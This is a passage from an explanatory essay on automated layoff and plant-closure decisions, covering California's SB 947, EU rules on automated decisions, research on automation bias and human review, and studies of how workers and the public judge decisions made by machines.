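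In the same survey, 91% said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with. But managers can disagree only with recommendations they have examined, and 80% of those who were very confident in AI's layoff decisions had let it decide unsupervised, compared with 14% of those who were not very confident.

Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) covers a similar survey of 1,342 managers, 20% of whom said they let AI make decisions without human input. The two surveys used different questions, so they can't show that the practice doubled in a year. Unions and their allies cited the 20% figure when they asked California's legislature for a law.

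### California's No Robo Bosses Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bans employers from relying solely on a system to discipline or dismiss someone, and sets rules for an employer that relies on one "primarily". The employer must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on a system and, if the worker asks, describe the data about them that the system used.

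An employer that gives the software less weight has none of these duties, and the law doesn't define "primarily relies". The National Law Review (2026) predicts litigation over the phrase. Employers have a reason to say that a score was only one of several factors. But if the state sues and shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. That would make it easier to bring a case like the one against Meta, though someone would still have to show that the company used a system.

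The corroboration requirement is weak. The reviewer may consult personnel files, peer reviews or witnesses, but she may also use the same data that produced the score. In the earlier example, a worker who took four months' leave ranked below a slower colleague because her output for the year was 80 and the colleague's was 96. A reviewer can corroborate that score just by confirming that the worker's output was 80. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), a draft from June 2026 would have required "an independent investigation". An investigator would have had more reason to ask why the figure was 80. Dismissing the worker could still break the law on family leave, and SB 947 separately bans using a system to violate employment law.

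The same draft would have banned employers from basing employment decisions on predictions of a worker's behaviour, but the final law doesn't. That ban might have outlawed forecasts of who will perform best, the use of automation that research on formulas supports most strongly. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which reproduces successive summaries of the bill, shows that legislators also removed workers' right to sue for damages and gave them a description of their last 12 months of data instead of a copy. They limited the law to employees, so it doesn't protect a self-employed driver whose app locks him out. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is 1% of a $50,000 salary, although public prosecutors can also ask a court for punitive damages.

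Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), it would have covered virtually all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and would usually have required employers to give notice before using a system. HR Dive reported that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that applied to "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the bill's limits on customer ratings would remove a useful way to reward good employees.

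Employers opposed both bills. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained in a 2025 letter, *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment*, that SB 7 regulated even low-risk uses and that any misstep would lead to costly penalties. In June 2026 a similar coalition said much the same about SB 947, and added that the bill would discourage the development of tools that can combat bias. The objection about bias is serious, since software can make discrimination easier to detect. But the final law lets firms keep their tools, and a firm that can't support a dismissal from its own records could hardly show that the tool behind it was unbiased.

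### Europe's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A firm can avoid Article 22 by involving a human in the decision, so courts have had to decide how much involvement is enough.

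The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on human review in April 2023, in a case about drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. A lower court had accepted in 2021 Uber's claim that employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases, but the appeal court held that Uber hadn't shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about how Uber had made the decisions. Later that year a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply. The ruling puts pressure on firms to keep evidence of what their reviewers did, but it concerned individual drivers and didn't give them their work back.

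In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. By the same reasoning, software that ranks workers for dismissal could come under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a manager signs the list, though no court seems to have applied the ruling to a layoff.

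The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may automate decisions. Firms could then rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Dismissing someone is probably never necessary to perform her contract, so the change may matter more for hiring. The EU doesn't seem to have adopted the proposal by early October 2026.

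Article 22 and SB 947 both reduce a firm's duties when a person takes part in the decision, which gives the firm a reason to add someone who does very little. By contrast, a firm usually can't take a system out of the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act by adding a human, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that this category includes systems used to make decisions on promotion or termination, or to monitor and evaluate workers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says human involvement doesn't affect the classification but is required for compliance.

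The Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to defer them (Mondaq, 2026). For employment systems, they now start on 2 December 2027.

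An EU directive on platform work comes closest to meeting all the reviewer's needs. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them the authority to override decisions, and not punish them for doing so. The directive covers platforms such as Uber but not factories, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

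In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the European Parliament asked for rules covering all workplaces. Agence Europe found the Commission's reply vague, because it promised a legislative act but made it depend on talks with unions and employers. The talks are part of preparing a planned Quality Jobs Act, and the latest round ran until 28 September 2026 (European Commission, 2026). The Commission plans to publish its proposal later in the year. Algorithmic management is one of five priorities, but *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) warns that the Commission may not propose new measures on all five.

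### Whether the rules cover closures

The table compares how these rules would apply to software that ranks workers for dismissal and software that picks a plant to close.

| Rule | Ranking workers | Picking a plant |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 947 | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Article 22, EU data protection | Covered if no person plays a real part | Not covered if the system uses only data about plants |
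| EU AI Act | Covered from December 2027 if the software counts as AI | Unclear for AI, and unlikely for a conventional site-choice model |
| EU platform work directive | Covered for platform workers | Not covered |

SB 947 is the hardest to interpret. Its definition of an automated decision system covers processes derived from statistical modelling or data analytics that produce a simplified output and materially affect people, which is broad enough to include many site-choice models. But the duties apply only to a "disciplinary or termination decision", which the law doesn't define. Workers could argue that closing a plant terminates everyone in it. An employer could reply that the law's examples of supporting evidence are things like peer reviews and personnel files, and that the notice covers a worker's right to a description of her own data. A model that compares plants may use no data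 about her. The same legislature also mentioned mass layoffs explicitly in SB 951, when it wanted to regulate them. The employer has the better argument, although a court could disagree.

Article 22 is clearer because it belongs to a law about personal data. A plant's capacity, electricity bill and total payroll are not personal data, so a firm could let a model use these figures to choose which plant to close without anyone checking the decision. If the firm also fed in individual workers' records, the Article might apply.

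The AI Act doesn't clearly exclude closures. It covers systems intended for decisions affecting "the promotion or termination of work-related contractual relationships", and a closure ends hundreds of those. A firm could argue that it intended the system to plan production. It could also invoke the exception for systems that only do preparatory work. That exception excludes systems that profile people but might cover one that compares plants. The Act also applies only to AI, and the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI leave out some established methods of mathematical optimisation. The oldest software for choosing which plant to close may therefore be exempt altogether.

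European workers still have some protection, because firms must consult them about collective redundancies no matter how they chose which plant to close. In California, a firm has to give notice of a closure but doesn't have to consult anyone under these laws, so the gap matters more there.

### When a reviewer adds mistakes

Human review may not improve decisions, even where a law requires it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems because officials can say a human is in charge. He wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use a system.

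Whether review helps depends on how many errors there are to catch. Suppose a share *e* of the system's recommendations are wrong. The reviewer catches a share *d* of those, but also overturns a share *q* of the correct ones. The share of wrong decisions after the review is

*e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *q*.

The table shows what happens to 400 recommendations if she catches half of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the correct ones.

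| Wrong recommendations | Caught | Correct ones overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 16 | 56 |
| 40 | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| 20 | 10 | 19 | 29 |

The reviewer removes 24 errors from the worst system's decisions and adds 9 to the best system's. If software keeps improving, reviewers will have to get better at leaving correct results alone. The errors aren't equally serious, though. If she wrongly overturns someone's dismissal for lateness, the firm keeps a poor employee, which is usually less harmful than firing a good one. But if the firm has to cut a fixed number of jobs, someone else loses their job for each person she takes off the list.

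*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

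These averages come from older AI and mostly from short tasks, and none of the results is about closures. They still suggest that a reviewer is most useful when she knows something the system doesn't. An executive who has just heard that the valley's other large employer is leaving may have such knowledge, but a human resources officer looking at a list of scores usually doesn't.

Experience only partly protects people from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that the radiologists believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

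Newer experiments are closer to decisions about jobs. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for interview. Without AI, or with a neutral system, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the system favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were just as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that didn't. A layoff list could therefore be biased even if a person had approved every name on it.

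Reviewers can also accept more errors when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions for labelling images, and those who had to supply a correction whenever they said the AI was wrong accepted more of its errors. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot set up to give some wrong answers. Compared with working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their results, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

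### Reviewers at work

In real jobs, whether reviewers change a decision depends heavily on their working conditions. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system, reported that clerks lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors. These are better explanations for the low rate than accuracy, because the program relied on a short interview.

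Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They use a risk score to help decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a score. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they didn't depend on the score. This is good evidence that people don't always follow an automated system.

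Workplaces differ in whether disagreeing with an automated system is part of the job. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in health care, finance and management who regularly used AI systems. The doctors made the final decision, and checking the software was part of their normal practice. The bankers had to explain a system's loan refusals, which they could do little to change. Two bankers described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical bills or a natural disaster, and said there was little or no way to give the system this information.

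The managers were formally allowed to disagree with their systems but seldom felt free to do so. A recruiting director said that people had to explain themselves to the team only if they rejected a recommendation. Lee and colleagues call the general problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that people remain accountable for an outcome after the authority over it has moved to the software. Their 16 interviews are too few to show how common this is, and they don't report any layoff decisions. But a plant manager who has to announce a closure that a system chose would be in much the same position as the bankers.

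### Designs that have worked

The best-supported change is to make the reviewer form her own view before she sees the system's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice, with 199 people doing a task about healthy meals. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice with an explanation. They liked these designs least, so managers who are allowed to choose their firm's software will probably not choose one.

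Another approach is to have more people review the riskiest cases. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software scored each mammogram, then two radiologists read the high-risk ones and one read the rest, instead of the usual two for every image. *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the MASAI Trial* (2025), by Veronica Hernström and colleagues, reports that this found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The follow-up, published in 2026, found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. A firm could similarly assign two reviewers to the case of anyone who had been on leave or whose score was near the cut-off. But the trial tested the whole arrangement, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the software. Also, unlike doctors, who eventually learn which patients had cancer, a firm rarely learns whether it dismissed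 the right person.

A firm can at least measure whether its reviewers notice errors. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether their staff spot them. Before a layoff, a firm could add 20 deliberately wrong recommendations to a practice list of 400 names. If the reviewers approved all 20, the firm would learn that its review was a formality without anyone losing a job. Green thinks an agency should have to produce roughly this kind of evidence.

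No published study has tested any of these designs on dismissals or closures. Time is the easiest condition to meet for a closure, because the firm makes one decision and can spend weeks on it. Before seeing the model's result, each director could write down which plant she would close, why, and what fact would change her mind. The firm could then show her every plan with its cost, as Digital's analysts did for its managers, instead of a single recommendation. In the three-plant example, she would see that keeping C open and closing B costs only $6 million a year more than the cheapest plan, and could ask whether avoiding the harm in C's valley is worth that much.

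A reviewer who can disagree without being penalized is hard to find, because the directors and managers all answer to the firm that wants the savings. The commission that reviewed the American military base closures in 2005 could disagree more freely because it didn't answer to the Defense Department, had its own staff and held public hearings.

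## Whether workers and the public accept a machine's decision

The commission that reviewed the American base closures heard from towns whose bases were on the closure list, though most of those bases stayed on it. Hearings can matter even to people who lose, because people accept a loss more readily if they could put their case, heard honest reasons and saw the same rules applied to everyone. Psychologists call this kind of fairness procedural justice.

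In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some students could object before the target was final, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who could object beforehand thought the process was fairest. Those who could object only afterwards thought it was less fair, but still fairer than students who had no say did, even though their objections couldn't change the target. A firm might therefore make a closure feel fairer by holding a meeting to hear workers' objections, even if the meeting couldn't stop the closure.

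*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) concentrates on three standards for decisions about staff: consistency, accurate information and freedom from personal bias. Software is obviously more consistent than people, and people may also think it less biased. But workers may doubt the accuracy of its information because they feel that it reduces them to numbers and ignores context. Even engineers at Google rejected a proposal to let algorithms decide on hiring and promotion, although management could show that the algorithms were as accurate as people and more efficient.

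Nearly all the research concerns decisions about individuals, so it applies to choosing which workers to lay off. No published experiment seems to have compared how people react to the same plant closure when software chose it and when managers did.

### Judging a decision on paper

In most of these experiments, each participant reads one of two short stories that differ only in whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Researchers usually report *d*, the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. The last column of the table gives the chance, calculated from *d*, that a randomly chosen reader of the human version gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the machine version. The calculation assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, and 50% would mean no difference.

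| Decision | Source | Participants | *d* | Chance that the human version rates higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | Bigman and Gray | 241 | 1.61 | 87% |
| Risky surgery that succeeds | Bigman and Gray | 239 | 0.62 | 67% |
| Laying off or promoting half a workforce | Newman and colleagues | 199 | 0.50 | 64% |
| Performance review that could lead to dismissal | Newman and colleagues | 197 | 0.39 | 61% |
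| New personnel process, judged by university staff | Newman and colleagues | 1,654 | 0.11 | 53% |

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) covers decisions about parole, surgery, driving and military strikes, but not jobs. Parole is the closest of these to a dismissal. When participants rated how acceptable it was for each to decide on parole, a human committee scored 3.42 out of 5 and a supercomputer 1.80. For surgery, participants preferred a human doctor even when they knew the operation had worked, so they weren't only worried about bad results. They thought machines were less able to think than people and almost unable to feel, which statistically explained much of the gap in acceptability. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it claim emotions did not make it significantly more acceptable.

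In a study by Newman and colleagues, participants read that a company was laying off or promoting half its workforce, and that either division managers or an algorithm had picked the people. On a seven-point scale of fairness, the managers' decisions averaged 4.92 and the algorithm's 4.21. The algorithm's ratings were about equally low for layoffs and promotions. Participants assumed that the algorithm weighed more factors than the managers did, but that it gave less weight to leadership, attitude and potential. This second belief accounted for part of the gap in fairness ratings.

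The gap was much smaller among staff at a large private university, who read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The human team scored only 0.17 points higher than the algorithm. A process based on leadership and attitudes scored 0.28 points higher than one based on hours and profitability, whether the team or the algorithm ran it. Staff may therefore care more about what a process measures than about whether a person runs it. Only about 16% of those invited took part, and they may not have been typical.

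Adding a person does not always help. In another of these experiments, 189 people judged ways of setting bonuses. They thought a process led by an algorithm was less fair than one led by people, even if the human resources team could adjust the algorithm's results by up to 10%. They minded much less when the team decided and could consult an algorithm. Similarly, when Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide on a child's surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by a computer, 32 a doctor alone and 4 the computer. Yan, Yang and colleagues found that consumers also disliked companies' use of algorithms for personnel decisions, however accurate the algorithms were, but disliked it less when the algorithm only assisted. If a manager only signs a list drawn up by software, the people on it may still object, even if the signature meets a legal requirement for human review.

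### When people would rather have the machine

People can come to prefer a machine's decision to a human's, at least when they can see that the machine has a better record. Bigman and Gray asked people to choose between a doctor and a computer for the surgery decision. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But among people who read about only one of the two, a higher success rate did not make the decider significantly more acceptable. To persuade anyone, a firm would probably have to publish its managers' record next to the system's, and neither record exists for closures.

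Distrust of the manager can have the same effect. A worker who believes that her manager protects his friends might reasonably prefer to have software decide. Chao and Choi (2026), in the HKUST Business Review, describe someone who misses a promotion and starts to wonder about office politics. Their participants consistently thought an unfavourable decision was fairer if it came from AI. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues report a similar result in medicine, where people were more willing to have an algorithm decide when they felt threatened by inequality.

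Other researchers in Hong Kong and Macau found the opposite. CUHK Business School describes three experiments in which nearly 700 people imagined that an AI system or a manager was deciding on their promotion or performance review. They reacted worse to the AI and reported less commitment to the employer. Chao and Choi's result applies to bad news, which may explain some of the disagreement but can't explain all of it, because Newman and colleagues' participants disliked the algorithm just as much when it decided on layoffs.

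Those participants were judging other people's layoffs. In a laboratory experiment published in January 2023, participants risked dismissal themselves. A human boss or an algorithm dismissed one of every two workers, and the dismissed workers reacted more negatively when the boss was human. This is the closest experiment to a real layoff, but it has a serious flaw, because the algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker while the human bosses could dismiss whomever they liked. Workers may have preferred the clear rule, so a fairer test would have included human bosses who had to follow it.

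In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace in the video game Minecraft, where 382 people did production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture of the two. People with an AI manager put up with lower pay and worked as hard as before.

People may dislike the idea of a machine boss but resent its decisions less than a human boss's. César Hidalgo and colleagues offer a possible reason in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). They gave thousands of Americans dozens of scenarios in which either a person or a machine did something harmful or unfair, and found that people judge humans by intentions and machines by results. A dismissed worker may suspect that her manager wanted to get rid of her, but she is less likely to suspect that of a ranking program.

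### What the public tells pollsters

Representative surveys give a better picture of public opinion than these experiments, because most of the experiments used students or people recruited online. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, is based on interviews with more than 26,000 people across the European Union in spring 2024. More than 60% viewed robots and AI at work positively, while 84% thought that AI there needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Most disliked the idea of using such technology to dismiss workers automatically. Europeans seem to object to this use rather than to AI at work in general.

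*AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Pew Research Center, 2023) reports a survey of about 11,000 American adults. Only 7% favoured letting AI make the final decision on whom to hire, and 71% opposed it. More people opposed than favoured using data gathered by AI to decide whom to fire. Yet 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all job applicants the same way, and only 15% thought it would be worse. Many of those who oppose automated decisions apparently accept that AI would be more consistent.

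Pew asked its questions in December 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, so opinion may have changed since. Neither survey included a question about software that chooses which factory to close.

### How the news arrives

If managers agonised for months over which plant to close and then announced their choice in an automated email, workers might well resent it more than if a system had chosen the plant and the chief executive had told them in person. In December 2021 Vishal Garg, the head of the American mortgage company Better.com, dismissed about 900 people in a short video call. The public reaction was furious, even though a person had delivered the news.

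Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) compares two ways of announcing a pay cut. A manufacturer that had lost contracts cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one, the president explained the reasons at length, answered questions and expressed regret. At the other, an executive announced the cut in a brief meeting with little explanation. Theft rose at both plants, but considerably more at the second. With only two plants, something else about them could have caused the difference, but the result is valuable because the workers lost real money.

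For *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (2000), Lind, Greenberg and two colleagues interviewed 996 people in Ohio who had recently been fired or laid off. How fairly people felt they were treated when they lost their jobs strongly predicted whether they claimed wrongful dismissal. Joel Brockner reports in *Why It's So Hard to Be Fair* (2006) that 17% of those who felt very unfairly treated sued, compared with 1% of those who felt very fairly treated. Some may have remembered their treatment as worse because they were already in a dispute, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

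The president in Greenberg's study could explain the pay cut because he knew the reasons for it. Even a kind executive can't explain a plant's closure if she doesn't know why the system chose that plant.

### What acceptance would prove

People may come to accept automated layoffs because they get used to them. Newman and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how typical it was for managers or an algorithm to choose who is laid off or promoted. Managers scored 67 and the algorithm 38, and people who thought a process was more typical also tended to think it was fairer. If more firms automate these decisions, fairness ratings could rise even if the software doesn't improve. Familiarity is unlikely to remove the whole objection, though, because the belief that algorithms neglect personal qualities still mattered after the researchers controlled for how typical the process seemed.

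A firm that has done something wrong can also face less anger if a machine made the decision. In Bigman, Wilson and colleagues' *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), people read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its screening marked them down. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when a human specialist did the screening and 61 when an algorithm did (*d* = 0.42). People thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which accounted for the difference. In another of the studies, participants were less likely to hold the company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated.

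The first 240 participants had not shown a significant difference in outrage, so the researchers recruited more, which can make a chance result look significant. But the result held when they corrected for this, and also in five further studies, including one of 1,503 people in Britain (*d* = 0.26). Two of those studies concerned race and one concerned age, a common worry in layoffs. The explanation for the difference is less certain than the difference itself. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reports four studies with 1,252 people, who thought an algorithm was more sexist than a person who did the same thing.

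A modest drop in average outrage can have a large effect on collective action. Suppose a firm uses a biased ranking to lay off part of its workforce, and the remaining workers are as outraged as the people in the hiring experiment. Suppose also that each signs a petition for a union election only if her outrage is above 80. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, about 40% would sign if a manager had made the ranking and 28% if software had. American workers need signatures from 30% of their colleagues to get an election, so in this example the firm would avoid one by using software, even though it had treated people just as badly.

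Sometimes a firm reconsiders only because people are angry. If the Stellantis strikers had blamed a computer and given up, the firm might never have agreed to reopen Belvidere. Pay can also be low even if nobody resents it, and Chao and Choi warn that a system that feels fair may not get the audits that everyone would expect for a human manager.

Dislike of a system doesn't prove that it is unfair. But the complaint that software misses context is more than prejudice, because it can be checked. Luna, the AI shop manager, had no information about the offline conversations among the people it worked with. A firm that hears this complaint should find out which facts its system lacks before it tries to win people over with a friendlier announcement.

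Studies of made-up scenarios don't show how people react when their own plant closes. Someone rating the fairness of an imaginary layoff spends a few minutes on it and loses no wages or longtime colleagues. The laboratory workers did lose some pay, but not their careers. Researchers could learn much more by interviewing workers a year after real closures, including some that software had helped to choose. Firms would first have to tell those workers that software had been involved.
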